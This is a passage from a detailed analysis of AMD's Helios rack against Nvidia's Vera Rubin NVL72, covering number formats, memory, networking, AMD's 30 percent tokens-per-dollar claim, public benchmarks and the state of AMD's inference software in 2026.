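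Suppose the largest number in a block is 10. In MXFP4, a scale of 1 would cap it at 6, so the software uses a scale of 2. The available values are then 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, so 10 is rounded to 8 or 12, a 20 percent error. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.625, which makes the top value 9.75 and reduces the error to 2.5 percent. The other numbers in the block also get finer steps, and because NVFP4's blocks are half as long, one unusually large number reduces the precision of fewer others.

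The extra accuracy takes up some memory. Including its share of the scale, each number occupies 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 bits in NVFP4. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 531 GB in MXFP4 and 563 GB in NVFP4, compared with 500 GB without the scales.

A chip with a higher FP4 speed can still be less useful if its results are less accurate. When a model loses too much quality in 4 bits, its operator has to run the sensitive parts in FP8, where both companies' GPUs run at half their FP4 speed. StorageReview concludes that the only way to settle FP4 comparisons between the two vendors is to run the same model at the same accuracy and measure tokens per second.

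The format is less of a barrier for AMD's customers than it used to be. The older MI355X supports only MXFP4 for 4-bit numbers. Shan and colleagues found that the MI455X also supports NVFP4 in hardware, and that AMD had already published a working NVFP4 multiplication routine for it. Helios customers should therefore be able to run NVFP4 models without converting them, and Shan and colleagues say NVFP4 is fast becoming the default for models that developers distribute in 4 bits. But AMD's 15 percent claim covers only MXFP4, and its measured 20 petaflops may not apply to NVFP4 either, because AMD didn't specify which kind of scale it used.

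### How Nvidia nearly closed the gap in memory speed

The MI455X has 50 percent more memory than Rubin because it has 12 stacks of HBM4 and Rubin has eight, with 36 GB per stack on both chips. It would also have 50 percent more bandwidth if the stacks ran at the same speed, but Nvidia planned to run each of its stacks much faster, so in July AMD could claim only 6 percent more.

Every HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, or pins. To find the speed of each pin, convert the GPU's bandwidth from bytes to bits and divide by the number of pins:

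- MI455X: 23.3 TB/s × 8 ÷ (12 × 2,048) = 7.6 Gbit/s
- Rubin, as planned in July: 22 TB/s × 8 ÷ (8 × 2,048) = 10.7 Gbit/s
- Rubin, now: 19.2 TB/s × 8 ÷ (8 × 2,048) = 9.4 Gbit/s

Nvidia's original target for Rubin, in March 2025, was 13 TB/s, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. That works out at 6.3 Gbit/s per pin. By June, AMD was advertising 19.6 TB/s for the MI455X at about the same pin speed. Rubin would have had a third less bandwidth than the MI455X, and Shan and colleagues say Nvidia raised its target specifically to make up the difference.

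The new target was well above the original HBM4 standard. Memory makers had to rework their chips to reach it, which delayed Rubin's production, and Nvidia could use only the best of their output. In July, Shan and colleagues wrote that suppliers had solved these problems and called the gamble worthwhile. But Windows Report expected early shipments to run at about 20 TB/s because suppliers were falling short, and Nvidia's final figure was lower than that.

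When Nvidia lowered Vera Rubin's official memory bandwidth, AMD's lead grew from 6 percent to 21 percent. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* found that Nvidia did not change Rubin's computing speed or the rack's 20.7 TB of memory. Nvidia made larger cuts to the specifications of a separate server with eight Rubin GPUs, lowering its memory bandwidth by 26 percent and also reducing its memory capacity.

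At the launch AMD also said it had measured a bandwidth of 20 TB/s on the MI455X in a routine for generating text. That is 86 percent of the chip's peak and slightly more than Rubin's current theoretical maximum. AMD ran the test itself and reported only one routine, but the result makes its bandwidth lead more convincing than its FP4 lead, where it reached only half of its peak.

Rubin has one feature that could offset some of this disadvantage. It can use a small lookup table to calculate directly with weights that software has compressed to 3 bits, which the MI455X can't do. Going from 4 bits to 3 would cut the weight data the chip has to read by about a quarter. How much that helps depends on how many models stay accurate at 3 bits.

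### What 31 TB of memory holds

Burke considers AMD's claim about memory capacity its most defensible. The claim doesn't depend on number formats or sparsity, and Nvidia's revision didn't affect it. The capacity is valuable mostly because a model needs working memory for each conversation.

As a model reads or writes text, it stores data about every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The cache's size varies greatly between models. This example assumes 100 KB per token, which is plausible for a recent design that compresses the cache. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long book, then needs 12.8 GB.

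A trillion-parameter model in MXFP4 takes up 531 GB. With one copy in each rack, Helios has about 30.6 TB of memory left for conversations and Vera Rubin about 20.2 TB. Operators often run several copies instead, each on a smaller group of GPUs, so that less data travels between GPUs, but each additional copy takes up another 531 GB.

| Copies of the model | GPUs per copy | Conversations in Helios | Conversations in Vera Rubin | Helios's advantage |
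|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 2,388 | 1,578 | 51% |
| 9 | 8 | 2,052 | 1,242 | 65% |
| 18 | 4 | 1,674 | 864 | 94% |

With four GPUs per copy, the model fills almost half of the memory in Vera Rubin but less than a third in Helios, so Helios has room for nearly twice as many conversations. In practice both racks would hold fewer, because software also needs some of the memory. A different cache size would change the number of conversations but hardly affect the percentages.

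A full Helios rack would hold twice as many conversations as a full Vera Rubin rack but produce less than twice as much text, because its total memory bandwidth is only 21 percent higher. To write the next token of every conversation, a GPU has to read the model's weights and all the stored data for those conversations. When its memory is full, each pass takes 18.5 milliseconds on the MI455X (432 GB ÷ 23.3 TB/s) and 15 milliseconds on Rubin (288 GB ÷ 19.2 TB/s). Each user would therefore get at most 54 tokens per second from Helios and 67 from Vera Rubin.

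Helios's additional memory capacity is more useful when many conversations are idle. An AI agent may wait a minute for a program to finish, and a person may take longer to reply. Helios can keep more of these conversations in fast memory before it runs out of space and has to move them elsewhere or process their text again later.

Not every Helios customer will get this extra memory. Shan and colleagues say most of Meta's orders are for a custom version with half the compute dies and six shorter memory stacks. By that description, this version would have about 144 GB of memory, half as much as Rubin. They expect it to suit recommendation systems but consider it terrible for training or running language models.

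### Where Helios leads in networking, and where it doesn't

Nvidia reduced Rubin's scale-up bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s per GPU, or from 260 to 216 TB/s for the rack. AMD had claimed only to match the original figure, so Helios now leads by 20 percent. The 3.2 TB/s that AMD measured on working hardware is also above Rubin's new peak. A Helios GPU that lost its connections to one switch tray would still have 3.0 TB/s, as much as a Rubin GPU with all its connections working. These figures measure only bandwidth, and AMD has published no figure for latency.

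The scale-out claim is weaker because it depends on the third network card. A Helios rack with two cards per GPU has 28.8 TB/s, the same as Vera Rubin had in July. AMD reported measuring 190 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth, but this may have been on a two-card system. If the figure is for one direction, it would be 95 percent of the peak for two cards and 63 percent for three.

Nvidia's current figure is 32.4 TB/s, which would put a two-card Helios 11 percent behind. Nvidia doesn't explain the increase of 3.6 TB/s, but it may now be counting the 18 BlueField-4 cards that connect the rack to the rest of the data center. At 800 Gbit/s each, they would provide exactly that much. Helios has 18 cards for the same purpose, at 400 Gbit/s each, and AMD leaves them out of its total. Adding them would give Helios 45 TB/s with three cards per GPU, 39 percent more than Vera Rubin, and 30.6 TB/s with two,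 6 percent less.

Nvidia has a clear advantage in the link between GPU and CPU. Each Vera CPU provides 1.8 TB/s shared between two GPUs, while each MI455X has its own 256 GB/s link. Operators use this link to move idle conversations to the CPU's larger and cheaper memory. Moving the 12.8 GB conversation from the earlier example back to the GPU would take 0.1 seconds on Helios and about 0.03 seconds on Vera Rubin.

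The gap can be narrower in practice. Rubin's network cards connect through the CPU, according to StorageReview's summary of SemiAnalysis's findings, so traffic between racks uses the same link. At full speed, that traffic would take 200 of each GPU's 450 GB/s in one direction, leaving 250 GB/s, still almost double what Helios has.

Helios needs to move data out of GPU memory less often because its GPUs can hold more. AMD's reference design has 18 TB of CPU memory per rack, which customers can raise to 72 TB, while Nvidia offers up to 54 TB. Vera Rubin also lets a GPU load data from solid-state drives through its network card, bypassing the CPU. In Helios, that data has to go through the CPU and over the slower link.

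### Which differences matter for which work

Dividing peak FP4 speed by memory bandwidth shows that the MI455X can do about 1,700 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and Rubin about 1,800. Memory bandwidth limits jobs that need fewer calculations per byte, and computing speed limits those that need more.

Neither rack has a dependable lead in reading long prompts. A model processes the tokens of a prompt together, so the GPU can read a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, which makes computing speed the main limit. The MI455X is 15 percent faster on the dense figures, but Rubin is faster if the model benefits enough from sparsity. Long prompts also involve a lot of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Attention uses exponentials as well as multiplication, and Burke notes that AMD doubled the MI455X's speed for such functions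 compared with the MI355X. Peak FP4 figures don't cover such functions, so they are a poor guide to performance on the longest prompts.

When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time for each user. With a single user, the GPU does two calculations with each 4-bit weight, a multiplication and an addition. Each weight takes up half a byte, so the GPU does four calculations per byte, hundreds of times too few to keep the processor busy. Operators raise this ratio by serving many users at once with the same weights. But each conversation has its own cache, so memory speed still matters when conversations are long. *Vera Rubin NVL72* also names text generation with large caches as work that benefits from more memory bandwidth.

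Helios compares best with Vera Rubin in generation. Its 21 percent lead in memory bandwidth and 50 percent lead in memory capacity help, as does its faster scale-up network when a model is spread over many GPUs. Its advantage was smaller in July, when its bandwidth lead was 6 percent and the scale-up networks were equally fast. Nvidia's faster CPU link offsets some of this advantage for services that keep many idle conversations outside GPU memory.

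Only the dense figures apply to training, so Helios is 15 percent ahead in FP4 and FP8 and 26 percent ahead in FP16. It is also about 2.4 times as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which training uses for a smaller share of the work, such as keeping precise master copies of the weights. But an earlier Nvidia table listed Rubin at 400 teraflops for 32-bit matrix multiplication, against AMD's general 32-bit figure of 315, so Helios may not lead in every kind of 32-bit calculation.

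Training also needs much more memory per parameter than inference. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights, their master copies and the running averages that guide each update. A trillion-parameter model would take 16 TB, leaving about 15 TB in a Helios rack and less than 5 TB in a Vera Rubin rack for the intermediate results of each training step. Large training jobs can spread this data over more racks, but this sends more of it through the scale-out network.

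For a frontier training run across hundreds of racks, the number of network cards could therefore matter as much as the choice of GPU. Helios with two cards per GPU has 15 percent more peak computing speed than Vera Rubin but no more bandwidth between racks, so it has less bandwidth relative to its computing speed. With three cards per GPU, its bandwidth between racks exceeds Vera Rubin's by more than 15 percent.

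## Checking AMD's claim of 30 percent more tokens per dollar

AMD claims that Helios produces up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin NVL72. The claim is based on AMD's estimates of how many tokens each rack would produce and what an hour on each would cost, not on a test of the two racks. An error in either estimate would change the result, and simple arithmetic can show by how much.

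### How AMD arrived at 30 percent

AMD describes its method in two footnotes to the launch note. The comparison uses Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each request has 32,000 tokens of input (roughly 24,000 words) and 8,000 tokens of output (roughly 6,000 words).

AMD modeled Helios's throughput, the number of tokens each GPU produces per second, at three levels of user speed. For Vera Rubin, it used "published modeled specifications". Both throughput figures therefore come from simulations and may rest on different assumptions. For cost, AMD used an "hourly pricing projection of system GPUs based on market conditions".

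The footnotes don't give the throughput figures, the user speeds or the hourly prices. Burke reports that AMD's model showed double-digit gains in throughput per GPU at all three speeds, but thinks customers are unlikely to see these exact advantages. He considers modeled throughput a hypothesis that isn't enough to decide a purchase.

### Why user speed matters

Interactivity is the speed at which each user receives tokens. Sharing the model's weights among more users raises a rack's total output but makes each user wait longer for the next token.

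The trade-off is enormous. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Vera Rubin NVL72 systems from the same November benchmark:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | 90% of first tokens arrived within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

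Total output is 61 times higher in the second row. A vendor could make almost any rack look better than a rival's by running its own at the slow setting and the rival's at the fast one. A fair comparison measures how many tokens each rack produces at the same speed, set at a level users will accept.

AMD compared the racks at low, medium and high interactivity, which is the right approach, but it combined the three results into one "aggregate" without explaining how much each counted. If it added up the tokens, the low-interactivity result would dominate, making up 98 percent of the total in the example above. A company selling a fast coding assistant would learn little from such a figure.

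The high-speed result is also the hardest to model. When each user needs tokens quickly, the GPUs exchange many small messages, and delays in the scale-up network add up. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post for Nvidia, puts the latency of Nvidia's scale-up network at a third that of "off-the-shelf Ethernet alternatives". The post doesn't name Helios, but Helios uses off-the-shelf Ethernet switches.

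### How much error the claim can absorb

The advantage in tokens per dollar is the throughput ratio divided by the price ratio:

(Helios tokens per GPU-hour ÷ Vera Rubin tokens per GPU-hour) ÷ (Helios price per GPU-hour ÷ Vera Rubin price per GPU-hour)

AMD's model might give Helios 15 percent more throughput per GPU, which would fit Burke's "double-digit" description. In that case, an hour on a Helios GPU would have to cost about 12 percent less than an hour on a Rubin GPU (1.15 ÷ 1.30 = 0.885) to deliver 30 percent more tokens per dollar. With a 10 percent throughput lead it would have to cost 15 percent less, and with a 20 percent lead 8 percent less. Unless Helios's throughput lead is 30 percent, AMD's claim partly depends on a prediction about prices.

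The table shows what happens if Helios falls short of its modeled throughput while Vera Rubin performs as expected. The last column assumes the two GPUs cost the same per hour.

| Helios's shortfall | Tokens per dollar with Helios 12% cheaper | Tokens per dollar at equal prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% more | 15% more |
| 10% | 17% more | 3.5% more |
| 20% | 4% more | 8% less |
| 23% | the same | 11% less |

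A 20 percent shortfall would not be unusual for a new system. In June, AMD (2026) reported that software changes alone had raised the older MI355X's performance on DeepSeek V4, a large open model, more than 100-fold in under a month. That case is extreme because the model was new and the starting point was very low. Still, a throughput figure for new hardware depends heavily on when someone measures it, and an estimate that assumes finished software may describe performance that customers won't get for months.

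Vera Rubin could also fall short of its modeled figures. Nvidia lowered the GPU's official memory bandwidth by 13 percent in October, after AMD did its calculation. If the published model assumed the old bandwidth, and if memory speed were the only limit on output, Vera Rubin would produce 13 percent fewer tokens than AMD calculated. Helios's lead would then grow from 30 to 49 percent. The real effect would be smaller, since reading a 32,000-token prompt depends mostly on computing speed. Nvidia's software, meanwhile, has had several more months to improve.

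### What an hour of Helios costs

*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for Vera Rubin NVL72, but we can calculate what the rack would have to cost for AMD's claim to hold.

Networking and electricity add to the cost of the rack. Shan and colleagues expect the scale-out network to cost about $8,000 per MI455X in a very large cluster, or $576,000 per rack. In a November benchmark entry, Nvidia (2026) lists 101 kilowatts for 32 Rubin GPUs, or about 3 kilowatts per GPU including the equipment around it. The calculation below assumes that Helios needs the same power per GPU, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that the hardware lasts four years.

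| Cost of Helios | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Rack, at $5.25 million | $2.08 |
| Scale-out network | $0.23 |
| Electricity | $0.24 |
| Total | $2.55 |

The total leaves out the building, staff and interest, so actual costs would be higher. If Helios has a 15 percent throughput lead, AMD's claim holds only if Vera Rubin costs $2.88 per hour, 13 percent more than Helios. If the network and electricity cost the same for both, a Vera Rubin rack would have to cost about $6.1 million, 16 percent more than a Helios rack. Including other costs that are the same for both would raise the required rack price further. If a Vera Rubin rack also cost $5.25 million, Helios would deliver only the 15 percent more tokens per dollar that come from its higher throughput.

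These costs matter to a company that buys racks. AMD's footnote instead uses projected hourly prices, which suit a company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider. Rental prices depend on demand as well as cost. If cloud providers charge less for Helios because customers expect more trouble with its software, part of the advantage in tokens per dollar is compensation for that trouble. Nvidia could also cut its prices in response. Neither calculation gives the final price for some of AMD's largest customers, because AMD has granted them warrants for its shares.

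Idle time can reduce a price advantage. The GPU costs $2.55 an hour only if it works every hour for four years. If it works 70 percent of the time, each useful hour costs $3.64. This doesn't affect the comparison if both racks are idle equally often. But if Helios lost three more months than Vera Rubin to repairs or software problems over the four years, it would produce 6 percent fewer tokens for the same purchase price, and a 30 percent lead would shrink to about 22 percent.

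The copper wiring that critics object to could affect the cost mainly through downtime. Shan and colleagues put the cables at the back of the rack and the flyover cables at $68,928 together, excluding retimers, which is 1.3 percent of a $5.25 million rack. A few weeks of downtime from bad connections could easily cost an operator more than the cables did.

Some operators are limited more by electricity than by money. A company with a fixed 100-megawatt supply wants as many tokens as possible from each megawatt, and may pay more per GPU to get them. AMD's 30 percent claim doesn't cover tokens per megawatt, which Nvidia has made its main sales argument for Vera Rubin.

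### The 34-fold gain over AMD's previous GPU

AMD also claimed at the launch that the MI455X delivers 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X. It based this figure on "measurements and calculations" with DeepSeek V4 Flash, running in FP4. At least part of the figure therefore comes from working hardware, though AMD doesn't specify which part.

According to xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud*, the gain ranges from 4-fold to 34-fold and is largest when each user gets tokens quickly. The lower figure roughly matches the fourfold increase in peak FP4 speed per GPU. The higher figure probably reflects the limits of the older MI355X system. Operators serve each user faster by spreading the model over more GPUs, but the MI355X has only eight on its fast network. Near its top speed per user, it can serve very few people at once, so its throughput falls close to zero and the new system's relative gain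 becomes very large.

The result is evidence that AMD had the new GPU running a real model in July. It doesn't help a buyer choose between AMD and Nvidia, because it compares two AMD products.

### What others have measured since July

Two sets of public benchmarks, MLPerf and InferenceX, could test AMD's claim. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets common rules for MLPerf and publishes companies' results. For InferenceX, SemiAnalysis runs open-source inference software on many kinds of chips and updates the results as the software improves.

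By early December 2026, Vera Rubin had results from both kinds of test, while Helios had no confirmed result from either. In August, SemiAnalysis said that Rubin would join its AgentX tests that month and that the 72-GPU MI455X system would follow "later this year". AMD said in July that Meta had begun testing its workloads on Helios racks, but gave no throughput figures.

AgentX is an InferenceX scenario built from about three months of SemiAnalysis's work with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The benchmark replays those sessions with different numbers of users and keeps the pauses while an agent runs a tool or a person thinks. Shan and colleagues report that the median request has 140,000 input tokens and 396 output tokens. Typically 99.2 percent of the input repeats earlier text, so a system with unlimited cache would have to process only about 1,100 new tokens.

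AMD's workload has 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, a ratio of four to one, while AgentX has about 350 input tokens for every output token. AMD's test mostly measures how fast the chips process input and generate output. As SemiAnalysis explains, AgentX also depends on how much earlier text the system can keep cached, how quickly it can move that text between machines, and whether it sends each request to the GPUs that already hold the text. Helios's larger memory should help it keep more text cached. Vera Rubin's faster link between GPU and CPU should help when the cache no longer fits in GPU memory. A 30 percent lead on AMD's workload could therefore be larger or smaller for coding agents, or disappear.

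The published Vera Rubin measurements compare it with Nvidia's older racks:

| Test | Compared with | Vera Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|
| AgentX workload, run by Nvidia in August | GB300 | up to 30 times the tokens per megawatt |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, September | GB300 | 95% faster |
| AgentX, run by the vLLM team and Nvidia, October | GB200 | 7.8 times the tokens per GPU |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, November | GB300 | 11 times the tokens per kilowatt |

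The MLPerf Inference figure comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The October figure, which compares the two racks at the same interactivity, comes from vLLM (2026), whose open-source software serves models to users. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the 30-fold gain when Nvidia published it. Nvidia also claimed that Vera Rubin cut the cost per token to as little as 1/35 of the GB300's.

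The measured gain for one rack thus ranges from twofold to 30-fold, depending on the model, the speed per user and whether the tester reports results per GPU or per unit of power. A 30 percent difference between two vendors is much smaller than that range.

The MLPerf Endpoints result shows where the large numbers come from. The benchmark uses coding sessions and business workflows, checks the model's tool calls against reference answers, and tests separately whether it can still solve programming problems. Nvidia's entry ran Kimi K3, a successor to the model in AMD's estimate, and required an average of at least 50 tokens per second per user:

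| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

At this speed, the GB300 system handled one request per GPU, while Vera Rubin handled 32. The gain is 28-fold per GPU but 11-fold per kilowatt, because the entry lists two and a half times as much power per GPU for Vera Rubin. Nvidia described the Vera Rubin result as provisional until MLCommons verifies it. The test used less than half a rack, so it does not show how well a model runs across all 72 GPUs.

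These figures can't be combined with AMD's to compare Vera Rubin with the MI455X, even though the older GB300 and MI355X sometimes perform similarly. Nvidia's figure, that Vera Rubin is up to 30 times better than GB300, is for DeepSeek V4 Pro per megawatt. AMD's figure, that the MI455X is up to 34 times better than the MI355X, is for the Flash version of the model per GPU. Each is also a maximum, probably at a different user speed.

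One article does report a measured result for the MI455X. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, gives 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on the model DeepSeek-R1 in a November MLPerf test, up to 30 percent more than Vera Rubin, and attributes the comparison to AMD. There are good reasons to doubt this result. The test Hart names belongs to MLPerf Inference, whose v6.1 results came out in September. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, reported that AMD's entry in that round was a cluster of 512 older MI355X GPUs. Hart also cites a benchmark result for Vera Rubin while describing it as a product still to come. Even if the number is right, it wouldn't support a claim about interactivity or cost. It comes from an "offline" test, in which the system receives all its work at once and no user is waiting.

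AMD's 512-GPU cluster had the highest throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in the September round, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Nvidia's largest GB300 and GB200 entries had 288 GPUs, so AMD used 78 percent more chips. The result is good evidence that AMD's software can run a large inference cluster, but total throughput isn't enough to determine which chip is better value.

AgentX tests of the MI355X provide better evidence on cost. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that the chip, running AMD's own inference program, ATOM, delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, but only at some user speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* also put the MI355X ahead on part of the range. A lead for Helios is plausible, since AMD had already beaten an Nvidia rack on performance per dollar with an eight-GPU system. But that lead depended on user speed, and AMD's single figure of 30 percent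 doesn't show whether Helios's lead would too.

According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs did badly on Kimi K3 in these charts partly because nobody had written the specialized code they needed. An early Helios result could be poor for the same reason, so a buyer would need to see whether it improved over the following months.

### A test that would settle it

A useful test would run both racks with the same model, at the same accuracy, on production hardware and software that any customer can get. It would increase the number of users step by step and record the throughput, the speed per user and the wait for the first token. It should include AMD's workload of 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, to check the original claim, and AgentX, to see whether the result holds for agents. Both racks should run for several weeks so that the results reflect failed links and restarts.

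Nexithon Technologies describes three benchmarking efforts from November: an index from the research group Epoch AI that rates chips in GB300 equivalents, a scorecard from the companies WEKA and Nebius with nine measures of inference economics, and MLPerf Endpoints, which publishes results across a range of loads. Nexithon recommends that buyers compare goodput per dollar, where goodput is only the output that meets the buyer's speed requirements.

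Public benchmarks still can't provide the price, so a buyer has to use its own quotes for the racks, network and power, and ideally test both systems with its own model and traffic. The decision then depends on the two ratios in AMD's calculation, relative output and relative cost. If Helios produces 95 percent as many useful tokens per GPU-hour as Vera Rubin in the buyer's test, it saves money only if its full hourly cost per GPU is more than 5 percent lower.

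## Whether the software is ready for frontier training and inference

Buyers who test Helios are testing AMD's software as much as its hardware. By December 2026, AMD had run at least one large model on Helios at high speed, but its public software releases still didn't list the MI455X as a supported chip. Neither AMD nor its customers had published a measured training result.

### What software a 72-GPU rack needs

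Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a framework in which one line of code can multiply two large grids of numbers. To run that line, the GPU needs a kernel, a small compiled program that performs one operation on one type of chip. A fast kernel cuts the grids into tiles that fit in the chip's small internal memories, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the job. On the older MI355X, using separate settings for large and small batches of tokens raised one model's output by 7.8 to 9.4 percent, according to vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026).

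Communication libraries move data between GPUs. AMD's RCCL combines results from all the GPUs in a job, and its newer MoRI handles the transfers that large-scale inference needs. Serving frameworks collect users' requests, group them into batches and track each conversation's cache. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source frameworks, and AMD develops its own, ATOM. Helios needs other software to run its scale-up network and monitor its power and cooling. AMD says the rack works with Slurm and Kubernetes, two common systems for assigning jobs to machines.

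Developers change these programs constantly, and a change written for Nvidia's GPUs can stop a program from working on AMD's. Automated tests are the main protection. If a gating test fails, developers can't add the change until they fix it, while other tests only report the failure. A framework whose gating tests don't run on AMD hardware can work on an AMD GPU one week and fail the next.

### Why the MI455X needs new kernels

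Programs compiled for the MI355X (called gfx950 in compilers) cannot run on the MI455X (gfx1250) because the two chips have different instruction sets. The MI355X runs threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 64, while the MI455X runs them in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do. The MI455X also has different matrix instructions, a new unit for copying blocks of data, and one large level of cache instead of two.

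A compiler can translate code written in a higher-level language, such as OpenAI's Triton, for either chip. But AMD's fastest kernels rely on details of the older hardware, so engineers have to rewrite or retune them for the new chip. Days before the July launch, LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project, still had only preliminary support for the new chip, according to Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves*.

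Nvidia had less of this work to do, because Rubin's instruction set is very similar to that of its predecessor, Blackwell. AMD's change may still help it later. Shan and colleagues consider the new instruction set a near copy of the one in Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs, which should make it easier to adapt methods that work on Nvidia's chips. They also expect the simpler cache to ease a long-standing difficulty for AMD's kernel writers. For now, AMD has to maintain and test two sets of kernels.

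### Splitting up the work of inference

Inference has two stages: prefill, which processes the prompt and depends mostly on computing power, and decode, which generates the reply and depends mostly on memory bandwidth. If the same GPUs do both, a long prompt can interrupt other users' replies. Large operators therefore run the stages on separate machines, a technique called disaggregated inference, and choose how many machines each stage gets.

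The prefill machine must then send the conversation's cache to the decode machine. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1 produces about 290 MB of cache. In a test between two MI355X servers, AMD's network cards moved data at 341 Gbit/s, which would deliver that cache in about 7 milliseconds. With DeepSeek-R1, splitting the stages gave the MI355X two to three times the throughput at the same speed per user. But AMD's split setups often performed only slightly better than a single server, or worse, so the technique helps only when the software coordinates it well.

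The other technique, wide expert parallelism, spreads a mixture-of-experts model over many GPUs. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight per token. On an eight-GPU server, each GPU has to hold 32 of a layer's experts. With 64 GPUs, each holds only four, which leaves more memory for conversations.

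Spreading the experts also makes better use of memory bandwidth. Suppose each GPU is generating text for 32 users:

| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per GPU | 32 | 4 |
| Tokens in each step | 256 | 2,048 |
| Average tokens per expert | 8 | 64 |

With 64 GPUs, each expert processes eight times as many tokens each time a GPU reads that expert's weights. Nvidia reports that spreading experts over 16 or 32 GPUs in its GB200 rack, rather than over four or eight as in smaller setups, raised output per GPU by up to 2.28 times.

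Spreading experts across GPUs creates heavy traffic, because in every layer that has experts, the GPUs must send each token's data to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. According to LMSYS's *Win on TCO* (2026), MoRI shortens these transfers on the MI355X by sending the data as 4-bit numbers and returning the results as 8-bit numbers. Scaling the returned numbers more finely improved accuracy by about 2 percent.

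Wide expert parallelism is one of the main reasons to connect 72 GPUs with a fast network. Without it, an operator can still fill Helios with separate copies of a model on four or eight GPUs each, but the rack then works much like a group of ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that software changes in March 2026 raised the MI355X's throughput 7.7-fold in 25 days, yet it remained about five times behind Nvidia's GB200 rack. Most of the AMD setups used neither technique. Some of that gap came from hardware, because the MI355X's fast network connects only eight GPUs.

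### What SemiAnalysis found in July

Two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues published an audit of AMD's software, based largely on public code. They found that basic support for the MI455X was arriving quickly, but described the state of wide expert parallelism as "no WideEP anywhere".

| Software | State on the MI455X in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | Basic support added in mid-July, for a ROCm version not yet released; several of the most valuable kernels missing |
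| AMD's kernel libraries | Well over 100 proposed changes since spring; main kernel for spreading experts unfinished |
| SGLang | A nightly build with no tests; the included version of MoRI predated support for the chip |
| vLLM | Four models running on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results |
| ATOM | Cache transfer built for Helios's network but tested on other hardware; no wide expert parallelism |

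Some of these gaps looked easy to close. MoRI's developers had already added support for the MI455X's 32-thread groups, but in a newer part of the library that SGLang didn't yet use. Shan and colleagues expected wide expert parallelism to work once AMD connected SGLang to that part. Cache transfer, the part of disaggregated inference that runs mostly on the CPU and network card, needed little adaptation.

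Testing was a bigger concern. AMD had planned to run nightly automated tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by launch. It missed that date, and the new one was reportedly October, although AMD was trying for August or September. AMD also wanted vLLM's gating tests on its GPUs to reach at least 90 percent of the coverage on Nvidia's. Its engineers were getting closer to that target until managers moved GPU clusters to other teams.

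Shan and colleagues traced these delays to a shortage of GPUs inside AMD. The company relied heavily on temporary clusters at cloud providers, and its engineers complained of having to move between providers. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X GPUs in July and planned 6,000 more MI325X and MI355X GPUs later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimated that AMD would still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers have.

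They also reported real progress on the MI355X. AMD published its first setup combining disaggregated inference with wide expert parallelism in January 2026, about two years after open-source developers did so for Nvidia's GPUs. By the summer, AMD had a disaggregated setup for MiniMax M3 on the day the model came out, SGLang was running nightly tests of disaggregated inference on two MI355X servers, and AMD had run models with their experts spread over 16 GPUs. In May, AMD's *Win on TCO* (2026) claimed that the MI355X could match or beat Nvidia's B200 on cost when both used disaggregated inference. Results still varied a lot. On another model, GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis found Nvidia up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user.

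Combining the techniques sometimes caused errors as well as slowdowns. Before March, one combination scored close to zero with DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while a simpler setup got more than 95 percent right. AMD fixed that fault, and in June it fixed another, in which a kernel read uninitialized memory and the model wrote fluent but wrong answers. In July, accuracy still fell from about 94 percent to 80 percent with 64 requests at once, and AMD declined to prioritize a fix. Speed tests alone would have missed all three faults, so a buyer should also check accuracy at every load it plans to use.

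Despite these findings, Shan and colleagues now saw "a great chance of success" for AMD if it solved its problems with rack production and internal GPU capacity. They had once given it no chance of catching up with Nvidia.

### AMD's answer, and Anthropic's port

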